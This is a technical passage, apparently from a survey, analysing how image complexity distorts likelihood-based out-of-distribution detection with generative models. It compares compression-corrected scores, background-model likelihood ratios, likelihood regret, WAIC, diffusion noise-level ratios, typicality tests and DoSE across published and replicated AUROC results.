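Corrected Glow has the higher average score if each group counts equally, but CFlow does if each experiment counts equally. CIFAR-10 to SVHN makes up a fifth of the average over groups and less than 2% of the average over experiments. Without this pair, the average over groups would be 0.65 for corrected Glow and 0.75 for CFlow, so the pair causes the change in rank.

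The one-class experiments are less vulnerable to complexity gaps. Airplanes against a plain sky may be simpler than most other CIFAR-10 images, which would help likelihood when airplanes are the ID class and hurt it when they are among the OOD classes. Each class takes one turn as ID data, and the classes are equally large, so a fixed score that ignores the training data, such as file size, must average exactly 0.5 across all the turns. Plain Glow likelihood scored 0.538 on these experiments, barely above that average.

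Complexity isn't the only reason rankings depend on the choice of datasets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared four detectors built on classifiers, which train on class labels, across 16 benchmark pairs. No detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis method, which is based on distances between image features, beat the confidence-based method ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 with a tenth of the training data. An unstable ranking is therefore a reason to check for a complexity effect, but doesn't prove one.

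### Why a high score is ambiguous

A model that detects unfamiliar images and one that responds only to complexity can have the same AUROC. The table shows five invented cases in which a detector flags images with long code lengths and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 bit per dimension in both datasets. The first column is the extra code length from encoding OOD images with a model that doesn't fit them, used here as a stand-in for novelty.

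| Extra bits from poor fit | Extra bits from complexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.92 |

The first three cases have the same amount of novelty. Making the OOD images more complex inflates the AUROC, while making them simpler pushes it below chance and hides the novelty. The three cases with an AUROC of 0.92 include one with no novelty and one where novelty is the only difference between the in-distribution and OOD images, so readers can't distinguish them if a benchmark reports only the AUROC.

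A two-sided detector's score rises when the complexity gap is large enough in either direction. The detector can also miss OOD images when the model's poor fit lowers their likelihoods about as much as their low complexity raises them, leaving the likelihoods ordinary.

Variation in complexity among images can hide novelty even when the two datasets have the same average complexity. It widens the spread of scores within each dataset, as it did in Rao and Moyer's membership tests. If poor fit adds 0.5 bits to the novel images' scores and there is no complexity gap, reducing the standard deviation within each dataset from 1 bit to 0.3 would raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.88. A low AUROC on a well-matched pair may therefore mean that the detector has a usable signal obscured by variation between simple and busy images.

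Separating the two columns in real data would require knowing the entropy of each dataset or the KL divergence between the OOD distribution and the model. Kim and Yoon note that computing this divergence is generally infeasible, and they expect that detectors would have to rely on prior knowledge of when likelihood fails.

Flipping images partly avoids the complexity confound because it changes their arrangement while leaving their complexity almost unchanged. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) uses horizontally and vertically flipped copies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as OOD data, and reports that most earlier methods detect them at close to chance. Detectors that depend on a complexity gap would be expected to do this badly, but the result isn't strong evidence against them, since a detector could reasonably accept a frog facing left instead of right. Vertical flips, which produce upside-down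 trucks and house numbers, are a fairer test.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model has learned the ID distribution well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a model with one adjustable parameter, μ. Setting μ to 0 reproduces the ID distribution exactly, but the AUROC is highest as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model's KL divergence from the ID distribution is infinite. In another of the paper's experiments, detection improved steadily as the researchers made a model worse by moving its covariance matrix toward the identity.

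Lu and colleagues argue that corrections can improve detection while leaving a model's preference for simple images largely intact. If a method raises the score from 0.08 to 0.95 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, it has overcome the reversal on that pair. That score doesn't show that the method has learned what the images depict, because the smaller-file rule reaches 0.923 on the same pair without learning anything about animals, vehicles or house numbers.

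## Subtracting compressed size from the likelihood score

If simple images get high likelihoods because they take few bits to describe, one remedy is to estimate those bits with an ordinary compressor and subtract them. Serrà and colleagues proposed this in 2019. Their complexity-corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A higher S marks an image as more likely to be OOD. The score compares two code lengths for the same image, one from the trained model and one from the compressor, and an image looks suspicious when the model saves unusually few bits over the compressor. The method needs no second model and has nothing to tune except the choice of compressor.

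### The compressor as a second model

A lossless compressor implies a probability for every image. If the compressed image takes dL(x) bits in total, that probability is

p₀(x) = 2^(−dL(x))

For any code that a decoder can read unambiguously, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so p₀ behaves like a probability distribution. Substituting it into the score gives

S(x) = (1/d) · log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

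which is a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model. Serrà and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian comparison of a general-purpose model with a specialized one. If both are equally plausible beforehand, S > 0 means that the image favors the general-purpose model and is probably OOD. They argue that the trained model will always predict ID images better than the compressor does, and that the compressor will do better on unfamiliar images, whether simple or complex.

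Published averages don't support a threshold of zero. Lin and colleagues' PNG sizes are 5.91 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 4.52 for SVHN, while Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, needs 3.464 and 2.389 for the same datasets. The average S is therefore about −2.45 for CIFAR-10 and −2.13 for SVHN. SVHN correctly has the higher score, but both averages are far below zero. The model needs fewer bits than PNG even for SVHN's house numbers, which it wasn't trained on, presumably because what it learned about neighboring pixels also applies to them.

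A threshold taken from the scores of ID images would avoid this problem, and Serrà and colleagues list it as another option. Their experiments use S only to rank images.

### What remains when entropy cancels

A code's average length is the entropy of the source plus the extra bits that the code wastes. This applies to the compressor as well as to the model. For images from a source q, with every term in bits per dimension,

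average S = [H(q) + KL(q‖p)] − [H(q) + KL(q‖p₀)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p₀)

The subtraction cancels the entropy, as intended, and leaves the model's excess bits over the entropy minus the compressor's. If the compressor's excess were the same on every dataset, S would rank datasets purely by how badly the model fits them. However, real compressors can have a larger excess on some kinds of image than on others.

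The next table extends the earlier invented example with a compressor and a more complex OOD dataset.

| Images | Entropy | Model's waste | Compressor's waste | Model's code length | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| Simple OOD | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Complex OOD | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 | −1.1 |

The model fits both OOD datasets equally badly, using 0.8 bits more than necessary on each. Likelihood alone misses the simple images because their score of 2.3 bits is below the ID average of 3.2, but S detects them. Likelihood alone would flag the complex images, but S misses them because the compressor uses so many unnecessary bits on them that S falls below its ID average.

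PNG may waste about the same number of bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A dataset's entropy is at most the code length of a Glow model trained on it, which is 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN. PNG therefore wastes at least 2.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.46 on SVHN. These are only lower bounds, and they combine measurements from two papers. If the true values are equally close, PNG's waste nearly cancels when comparing the datasets, and the difference in S mostly reflects the model's poor fit. Consistent with this, the average S differs by 0.32 bits between the datasets, and the CIFAR-10 model wastes at least 0.33 bits on SVHN.

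### Simpler and more complex OOD images

*Resultant* shows that the correction changes the gap between the average OOD and ID scores by the ID dataset's mean compressed size minus the OOD dataset's. It therefore helps when the OOD images are simpler and hurts when they are more complex, in proportion to the difference. In the invented example, it raises the gap for the simple images by 2.0 bits, from −0.9 to 1.1, and lowers the gap for the complex images by 1.6 bits, from 1.3 to −0.3.

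With PNG as the compressor, the correction adds 1.39 bits to the CIFAR-10 to SVHN gap, raising it from −1.075 to 0.32. It subtracts the same amount from the SVHN to CIFAR-10 gap. A Glow model trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits for SVHN images and presumably at least 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 needs that many. The SVHN to CIFAR-10 gap is then at least 1.41 bits before the correction but may be as small as 0.02 afterward. Likelihood's wide margin in this direction comes mostly from complexity, and the correction removes it.

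These gaps are between averages, but AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary. Within a dataset, code length and compressed size tend to rise together, so subtracting one from the other can reduce the variation. If each has a standard deviation of 1 bit and their correlation is 0.9, S has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or about 0.45. If the model uses 0.5 extra bits on the OOD images and the datasets are equally complex, the correction leaves the gap unchanged but raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79.

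If OOD images still score lower on average than ID images after the correction, a narrower spread also makes the result worse, because fewer OOD images rank above ID images.

### The original results, by compressor

Serrà and colleagues tested S with three lossless formats. The table gives the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD dataset | Likelihood | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
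|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |

S scored at least 0.994 with every compressor on the three grayscale datasets, the constant-color images, and the noise. It also scored higher than likelihood on all six datasets in the table, including natural photographs whose file sizes overlap heavily with CIFAR-10's.

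PixelCNN++ gained less. With FLIF, its AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.929 on SVHN but only from 0.526 to 0.535 on CIFAR-100, and it fell from 0.642 to 0.589 on TinyImageNet. With JPEG2000, the score on CIFAR-100 also fell, to 0.514, although Serrà and colleagues call TinyImageNet the only exception to the improvement.

Some of Glow's gain on photographs comes from comparing OOD images with ID images from its training set. Under S with FLIF, CIFAR-10's test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, up from 0.564 under likelihood. The correction made it easier to tell whether an image was in the training set, much as dividing by file size helped Rao and Moyer's membership tests. Glow's AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is therefore better compared with 0.618 than with 0.5. For PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.535 on CIFAR-100 and 0.514 on CIFAR-10's test images, which is almost no evidence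 that its scores separate CIFAR-100 from unseen CIFAR-10 images.

The choice of compressor matters most when the model is trained on FashionMNIST and tested on detecting MNIST. With Glow, S scored 0.493 using JPEG2000, 0.841 using PNG and 0.997 using FLIF, so changing only the compressor moved detection from chance to nearly perfect. With PixelCNN++, the scores were 0.687, 0.821 and 0.967. JPEG2000's wavelets suit smooth photographs better than small images with sharp edges, so it may compress the digits too poorly to offset their high likelihood.

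With FashionMNIST as the ID dataset, the color datasets and noise all scored at least 0.997, even though most of them are more complex than FashionMNIST. FashionMNIST images have three identical color channels, so a model trained on them probably uses so many extra bits to encode a color photograph that they more than offset the harm from the correction. Such pairs are weak evidence of how S performs when the datasets are similar.

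Serrà and colleagues observe a mild tendency for better compressors to give higher AUROCs. But for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 gave higher AUROCs than FLIF on four of the six datasets in the table, even though FLIF usually produced the smallest files. This may be because, according to the formula for average S, detection improves when the compressor wastes few bits on OOD images and many on ID images, while a better compressor may waste less on both. In the extreme case, a compressor identical to the trained model would give every image a score of zero.

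### Which compressor produced 0.950

The original paper is inconsistent about which compressor produced the best-known result for S, 0.950 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. The table comparing compressors lists 0.950 for FLIF and 0.787 for PNG. Two other tables, one comparing S with simpler scores and one comparing models of different sizes, attribute 0.950 to PNG.

The 0.950 more likely comes from FLIF. The summary of results in the main text also attributes it to FLIF, and Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.782 with PNG in 2026, close to the original's 0.787. With PNG, S does worse on this pair than the file-size detector, which scores 0.923 if it treats small files as OOD.

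The compressor label also affects a claim about model size. Serrà and colleagues report that larger Glow models tend to detect OOD images better. On SVHN, the AUROC is 0.765 for a model with two blocks of 16 flow steps, 0.783 with three blocks of 16, and 0.950 with three blocks of 32. If only the last figure comes from FLIF, most of the improvement comes from changing the compressor, because the PNG result for the largest model is 0.787.

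On all six datasets in the table above, the PNG result from the comparison of compressors is within 0.005 of the result for the middle-sized model. The only evidence that larger models help is therefore the improvement from the smallest model to the middle one.

### Replications

Three later papers tested S with other models or compressors. Osada and colleagues used Glow with JPEG2000, *Resultant* used a VAE with PNG, and Bomatter and colleagues used a flow-matching model with PNG. The table gives their AUROCs alongside the original results for Glow with FLIF. A dash marks a pair with no result.

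| Benchmark pair | Original, Glow and FLIF | Glow and JPEG2000 | VAE and PNG | Flow matching and PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.863 | 0.528 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.360 | – | – |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | – | 0.081 | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| SVHN to CelebA | – | 0.041 | – | 0.884 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.759 | 0.224 |
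| CelebA to SVHN | – | – | – | 0.077 |

In every replication, S at least partly corrects the reversal on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. S also works well on artificial images. With models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Osada and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.977 or higher on noise images at every level of block averaging, including the smooth images on which likelihood fails.

The gain on CIFAR-10 to CelebA mostly disappeared. The original score of 0.863 fell to between 0.507 and 0.615. For the VAE, S did worse than plain likelihood, which scored 0.572.

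Results with SVHN as the ID dataset range from almost complete reversal to almost perfect detection. Osada and colleagues report a score of 0.081 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, as bad as the original failure of likelihood on the reverse pair. Their SVHN model scored between 0.04 and 0.22 on all six photographic datasets. Likelihood alone usually does very well when the training data are as simple as SVHN, so in this setup the correction moves the failure to the other direction.

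Bomatter and colleagues tested all six ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Compared with likelihood, S raised the AUROC on the two pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID and lowered it on the other four. The average over the six pairs fell from 0.58 to 0.55. In *Resultant*, by contrast, S raised the average over ten pairs from 0.53 to 0.80. It raised the AUROC greatly on five pairs where likelihood fails, and lowered it by at most 0.083 on the five reversed pairs.

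### CelebA's conflicting results

On CelebA to CIFAR-10, the correction raised the VAE's AUROC from 0.278 to 0.759 but lowered the flow-matching model's from 0.728 to 0.224. The two models' AUROCs already differed before the correction, so the compressor can't be the only cause of the difference in their results.

Differences in how CelebA was cropped and shrunk could explain both results, because these steps affect how much fine detail the portraits keep. If CelebA was more complex than CIFAR-10 in the VAE experiment, the correction should help on CelebA to CIFAR-10 and hurt on CIFAR-10 to CelebA, as it did. If CelebA was simpler than CIFAR-10 in the flow-matching experiment, the effects should reverse, as they did. Measuring CelebA's mean PNG size in each setup would test this explanation.

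The datasets' relative complexity doesn't explain why the correction lowered the flow-matching model's AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077 with CelebA as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set. In the original experiments, SVHN images had much smaller compressed files than CIFAR-10 images, while CelebA's file sizes overlapped with CIFAR-10's. SVHN is therefore probably simpler than CelebA, and the correction should have narrowed the gap between their average scores.

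A narrower spread of scores could explain the lower AUROC. Suppose both datasets' scores have a standard deviation of 1 bit and SVHN's average is 1.3 bits below CelebA's. The AUROC is then 0.18. If the correction halves the gap to about 0.6 bits but reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 bits, the AUROC falls to about 0.08.

Whatever the cause, this result contradicts the Bayesian argument for S. An AUROC of 0.077 means that in more than nine out of ten pairs of a house number and a face, the model saved more bits over PNG on the house number, even though it was trained only on faces.

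### Why the replications disagree

Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from training images, while Bomatter and colleagues and Osada and colleagues used test images. The AUROC of 0.618 between CIFAR-10's test and training images gives a rough estimate of the effect. If all the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, and the shift is the same for every compressor, switching to test images would lower the original CelebA AUROCs from 0.794 to about 0.70 with PNG and from 0.701 to about 0.59 with JPEG2000. The replications that used the same compressors got 0.615 and 0.528, so the switch would account for more than half of the difference in each case.

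The same adjustment would lower the original PNG result on SVHN from 0.787 to 0.69, well below Bomatter and colleagues' 0.782. The close agreement between 0.787 and 0.782 may therefore be partly a coincidence that arose because a difference between the models offset the difference between training and test images.

S depends on the difference in compressed size between the datasets, so a compressor that enlarges this difference improves detection when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but worsens it when the datasets are swapped. JPEG2000 may be such a compressor. In the original experiments, it scored 0.974 on SVHN, while PNG scored 0.787. Osada and colleagues also used JPEG2000, and found both the strong result on SVHN and the severe failure with the datasets swapped.

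Scores can differ widely even with the same compressor. On CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, Glow with JPEG2000 scored 0.875 in the original paper and 0.360 in Osada and colleagues' test. The latter used only 1,024 images from each dataset, but that gives a standard error of about 0.013, far too small to explain the gap. The two groups used different software to write JPEG2000 files and trained their Glow models differently, and they may have shrunk TinyImageNet in different ways.

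A constant error in either code length, such as a fixed-size file header, shifts every score equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged, but an error in scale does change it. Many programs report log-likelihoods in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and a value in nats is 0.69 times the value in bits. Subtracting a file size in bits from a likelihood score in nats therefore gives the file size 1.44 times its proper weight.

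With the PNG and Glow averages above, this mistake would double the gap on CIFAR-10 to SVHN from 0.32 to 0.64. On SVHN to CIFAR-10, it would lower the smallest possible gap from 0.02 to −0.41. It would therefore improve the result on the standard hard pair and worsen it on the reverse pair, which is the pattern in Osada and colleagues' results. They don't state the base of their logarithm, so they may have mixed units, but JPEG2000 alone might produce the same pattern.

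The original paper defines its log-likelihoods in base 2, but its average for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 test images, 2.21, is surprisingly low for bits per dimension. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.12 bits with a PixelCNN. If the 2.21 is in nats, it equals 3.19 bits, which would be much more ordinary. This is only a hint that the reported average is in nats, and it doesn't show which units the paper used to compute S. Bomatter and colleagues state that both of their terms are in bits per dimension, so mixed units are unlikely to have caused the failures they found.

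S compares the bits a model wastes on an image with the bits the compressor wastes, so it works best when the model wastes many bits on unfamiliar images. The VAE in *Resultant* may be such a model. Its likelihood scored 0.999 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, and subtracting the compressed size lowered that only to 0.993. A model that also predicts other photographs well wastes fewer bits on them, which leaves S a smaller margin for detecting them.

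A single trained model, scored with all three compressors on the same test images, would separate most of these causes.

### Does a corrected score still favor simple images?

In April 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that a JPEG-based correction of Glow, inspired by S, still ranks simpler images higher. On CIFAR-10 test images, their "Glow+JPEG complexity" score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity.

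The sign of the JPEG term matters here. Lu and colleagues define JPEG complexity as the *negative* of the compressed length, so that larger values mean simpler images. Their score is also higher for images that the model finds more likely, whereas S is higher for images that it finds less likely. To match S, their score would have to be

log p(x) + length

in which the length offsets the high likelihood of simple images. Adding their "JPEG complexity" to the log-likelihood instead gives

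log p(x) − length

which rewards simple images twice. The paper gives no formula for the combined score, but its label describes the second version.

The reported correlations also fit the second version better. Subtracting simplicity from a score can only lower the score's ordinary (Pearson) correlation with simplicity, and adding it can only raise it. If log-likelihood and simplicity have equal variance and a correlation of 0.90, as Lu and colleagues found for PixelCNN++, the version that matches S would have a correlation of −0.22 with simplicity, and the version that rewards simplicity twice would have one of 0.97. The reported value is 0.96. Lu and colleagues use rank correlations, for which this calculation is only approximate, but the difference between −0.22 and 0.97 is too large for that to matter.

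The sign may also have been correct, but with the log-likelihood and the JPEG length on different scales. If the log-likelihood was a total over all 3,072 values and the length was per dimension, the JPEG term would be negligible and the combined score would rank images almost exactly as uncorrected Glow does. Uncorrected Glow would then need a correlation of about 0.96 with JPEG simplicity, higher than that of PixelCNN++, the diffusion model or iGPT. Computing that correlation on the same images would help settle the question.

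The 0.96 would then come from a score that either strengthens the bias or barely changes it, so it isn't evidence about S as Serrà and colleagues defined it. JPEG is also lossy, so its file length isn't the code length that the likelihood-ratio argument requires.

Lu and colleagues' broader point could still be right, since the definition of S doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to complexity. Suppose that within a dataset the model's code length rises by b bits, on average, for each additional bit of compressed size. Average S then changes by b − 1 bits, so it is independent of compressed size only if b is 1. S still treats simple images as more typical of the training data if b is greater than 1, but treats complex images as more typical if b is less than 1. In the latter case, a detector that uses S will tend to accept complex images.

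## Other ways to correct for complexity

Several other methods try to correct the likelihood score without simply subtracting a file size. Some remove complexity from the score, as S does, so that simple and complex images can be compared fairly. Others keep complexity as a second signal and treat an unusual amount of it as evidence that an image is OOD. If a benchmark's OOD images differed from its ID images only in being simpler, a score that removed complexity perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a score that used complexity as evidence could have an AUROC close to 1.

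### Likelihood ratios with a background model

S compares a trained model with a compressor. In 2019 Jie Ren and colleagues proposed replacing the compressor with a second generative model, trained on noisy copies of the ID images. The noise should destroy the specific content of the images but keep their general background statistics. With p as the model trained on clean images and p_b as the background model, the score is

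log p_b(x) − log p(x)

and a higher value marks an image as more likely to be OOD. For images from a source q, its average is KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p_b), so the entropy cancels as it does in S. The method assumes that the background model wastes about the same number of bits on every dataset. *Resultant* shows that the ratio changes the gap between the average OOD and ID scores by the background model's average log-likelihood on the OOD images minus that on the ID images. It therefore helps when the background model finds the OOD images easier and hurts when it finds them harder.

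*Resultant* reports that, with a VAE, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.235 to 0.961 when the model was trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST was the OOD set, but only from 0.249 to 0.298 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was the OOD set. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) lists much better published results for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, at 0.997 and 0.912. The amount of noise may account for some of the difference, and an unsupervised tester has to choose it without any OOD images.

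Osada and colleagues tried the ratio with Glow and got AUROCs of 0.542 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.015 on SVHN to CIFAR-10. They may have read the score in the wrong direction. A background model trained on noisy images should encode noise better than a model trained on clean ones, so pure noise should get a high OOD score, but their AUROC for detecting it is 0.008. Reversing the direction gives 0.992 on noise and 0.985 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, close to the 0.979 in *Resultant*. CIFAR-10 to SVHN stays near chance either way.

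Schirrmeister and colleagues instead train the second model on a broad collection of images. Osada and colleagues tested a version that used a Glow model trained on TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROC was 0.751 on SVHN, 0.941 on CelebA and 0.814 on TinyImageNet. With SVHN as the ID dataset, it was 0.950 on CIFAR-10. This was the only one of the five existing methods in the comparison to score above 0.60 on every OOD dataset. Osada and colleagues suggest that complexity shifts both likelihoods in the same way and so cancels out.

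The broad collection is outside information, however. The general model was trained on TinyImageNet, so the 0.814 doesn't measure detection of a dataset new to both models. The other photographs also resemble the general model's training data more than, say, X-rays would. On images unlike anything in either training set, both models could waste many bits, and either could waste more than the other.

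Zhang and colleagues use as their reference a local PixelCNN, which sees only nearby pixels and needs no outside data. Their full model improves on the local one mainly on CIFAR-10, its training dataset. The difference between the two models therefore separates CIFAR-10 from both SVHN, which takes fewer bits to encode, and CelebA, which takes more. Goodier and Campbell list AUROCs for this method of 1.000 with FashionMNIST as the training dataset and MNIST as OOD, and 0.969 with CIFAR-10 as the training dataset and SVHN as OOD. The method depends on the full model having learned large-scale structure that the OOD images lack, so OOD images with similar structure would be hard to detect.

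A single hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of hidden variables, can supply both likelihoods in the ratio. One comes from the ordinary encoding, and the other from encoding the image only in the upper layers and letting the model fill in the lower ones. *Resultant* tested an adaptive version of this ratio, which scored 0.942 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. It scored 0.347 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood scored 0.999, so it had mostly moved the failure from one pair to the other.

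### Likelihood regret and ensembles

Likelihood regret, which Zhisheng Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only a trained VAE and the test image. The detector calculates the image's approximate log-likelihood, fine-tunes the encoder on that one image with the decoder fixed, and recalculates the log-likelihood. The increase is the regret, and a large regret suggests an OOD image.

The method assumes that training has brought the encoder close to its best setting for ID images, so fine-tuning it should help more on unfamiliar ones. Complexity should affect the likelihood about equally before and after fine-tuning, so most of its effect should cancel in the regret, which is the difference between the two. But if the fixed decoder can't reproduce an unfamiliar image, fine-tuning the encoder may not help much, and the regret stays small. The method also has to optimize the encoder separately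 for each test image.

The table gives AUROCs from the VAE experiments in *Resultant*.

| Benchmark pair | Likelihood | Noisy background model | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.349 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.678 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.572 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
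| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.948 |

Regret detects SVHN well with a model trained on CIFAR-10 (0.855) and badly with one trained on CIFAR-100 (0.349). The two training sets have nearly the same average PNG size, so they differ from SVHN in complexity by nearly the same amount. Something else about the trained models must cause the drop.

Choi and colleagues instead proposed using the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It takes the average log-likelihood over an ensemble of models, usually five, and subtracts the variance, so a low value marks an image as OOD. WAIC assumes that the models disagree more about unfamiliar images, and it has no term that corrects for complexity. Its results for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN vary widely. Goodier and Campbell list a published AUROC of 1.000, *Resultant* reports 0.943 with VAEs, Osada and colleagues found 0.748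 with Glow models, and Bomatter and colleagues found 0.332 with flow matching. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original performance. In the flow-matching ensemble, the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily, perhaps because separately trained flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow does.

### Noise levels in a diffusion model

Goodier and Campbell build a likelihood ratio from a single diffusion model. The model's training loss is its error in predicting the noise in an image, averaged over noise levels t from 0 to T = 1,000. When the noise is faint, the network can easily pick it out of a smooth image but not a busy texture, so the error at low noise levels should mostly reflect complexity. At high noise levels, little fine detail survives, and the network relies more on what it has learned about large-scale content.

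Their score, the complexity-corrected likelihood ratio (CCLR), is

CCLR = E(<k) − E(<T)

where E(<k) is the average absolute error over noise levels below a threshold k, and E(<T) is the average over all levels. Each error has a weight of 0.5 + t/T, which gives the higher noise levels more influence. A low CCLR marks an image as OOD.

The measured losses only partly support the assumption about noise levels. With a model trained on FashionMNIST, the simpler MNIST images had lower errors at low noise levels and higher errors at high ones, as expected. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN had lower errors at all noise levels, so the complexity effect extends well beyond the lowest noise levels.

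On FashionMNIST to MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.784 with the full loss to 0.985 with k at half of T, and to 1.000 with k at a third of T or less. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the full loss scored 0.941, and the ratio scored between 0.947 and 0.964 depending on k. Goodier and Campbell call the 0.941 surprisingly good, but it conflicts with their own loss curves. If SVHN has the lower average error throughout, a detector that flags high error should normally score below 0.5. The 0.941 would make sense if low error had been counted as out-of-distribution. Flagging high error would then score 0.059, much like the reversal in other models. The benefit of the correction on this pair is therefore uncertain.

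In both test pairs, the OOD images are simpler than the in-distribution images, and a low error at low noise levels moves the CCLR score toward "OOD". A score that did little more than flag simple images could therefore succeed on both. The paper plots losses for the swapped pairs but gives no AUROCs for them, so it doesn't show whether the method also works when the OOD images are more complex.

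### Typicality tests

A typicality test is a two-sided test on likelihood. It assumes that ID images have likelihoods close to their average and that OOD images do not. For a single image, the score is

|−log p(x) − H|

where H estimates the model's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated H from images the model had generated, but detection was markedly better when they used the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.

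They designed the test for batches, so it uses the average of −log p(x) over M images instead of the value for a single image. They repeatedly drew batches of M images from held-out ID data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so the test should flag about 1% of ID batches. The table gives the share of OOD batches that it flagged with Glow.

| Benchmark pair | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
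|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet to SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Averaging over M images divides the spread of the scores by √M but leaves the gap between the datasets unchanged, so even a small difference in average complexity becomes detectable in a large enough batch. File sizes alone would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN about as well. By the earlier estimate, the gap in PNG size is about twice the standard deviation within each dataset. For averages of ten images, it is more than six times the standard deviation of those averages. Perfect detection of batches of ten on this pair is therefore weak evidence about what Glow has learned.

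The test fails when the ID and OOD likelihoods overlap, because no threshold can then reject the OOD data and keep the ID data. This happens with Glow trained on CelebA and tested on the CIFAR datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. The results also depend on the model. With FashionMNIST as ID and NotMNIST letter images as OOD, the test flagged 99% of two-image batches with a VAE but 1% of 25-image batches with PixelCNN.

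A variant for flows measures how far the length of an image's latent vector is from √d, the typical length for a Gaussian in d dimensions. Osada and colleagues found that, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this detected CelebA with an AUROC of 0.895 but SVHN with only 0.479. Their block-averaged noise images show how such a test can develop a blind spot:

| Width of the blocks in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
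|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the latent-length test | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.917 | 0.964 | 1.000 |

The most complex images land too far from the center of the latent space, and the simplest land too near it. An equally unfamiliar image of some intermediate complexity lands at the typical distance.

### Density-of-states estimation

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which Warren Morningstar and colleagues published in 2021, extends the two-sided test to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the latent term and the Jacobian term. The detector calculates all three for the training images and fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each. For a test image, it adds up the three log densities and classifies the image as OOD if the total is low.

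DoSE adds the log densities of its statistics, which treats them as independent, but the log-likelihood is the sum of the latent term and the Jacobian term. DoSE can therefore miss an image whose statistics are each ordinary but unusual in combination, such as a high latent term with a low Jacobian term.

Bomatter and colleagues found that, with flow-matching models, DoSE did only slightly better than typicality on their two pairs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, scoring 0.802 against 0.790 on SVHN and 0.432 against 0.421 on CelebA. Fitting the densities to held-out images instead of training images changed DoSE's scores little, to 0.812 on SVHN and 0.429 on CelebA. Goodier and Campbell list a published DoSE result with Glow that is much higher on SVHN, at 0.973.

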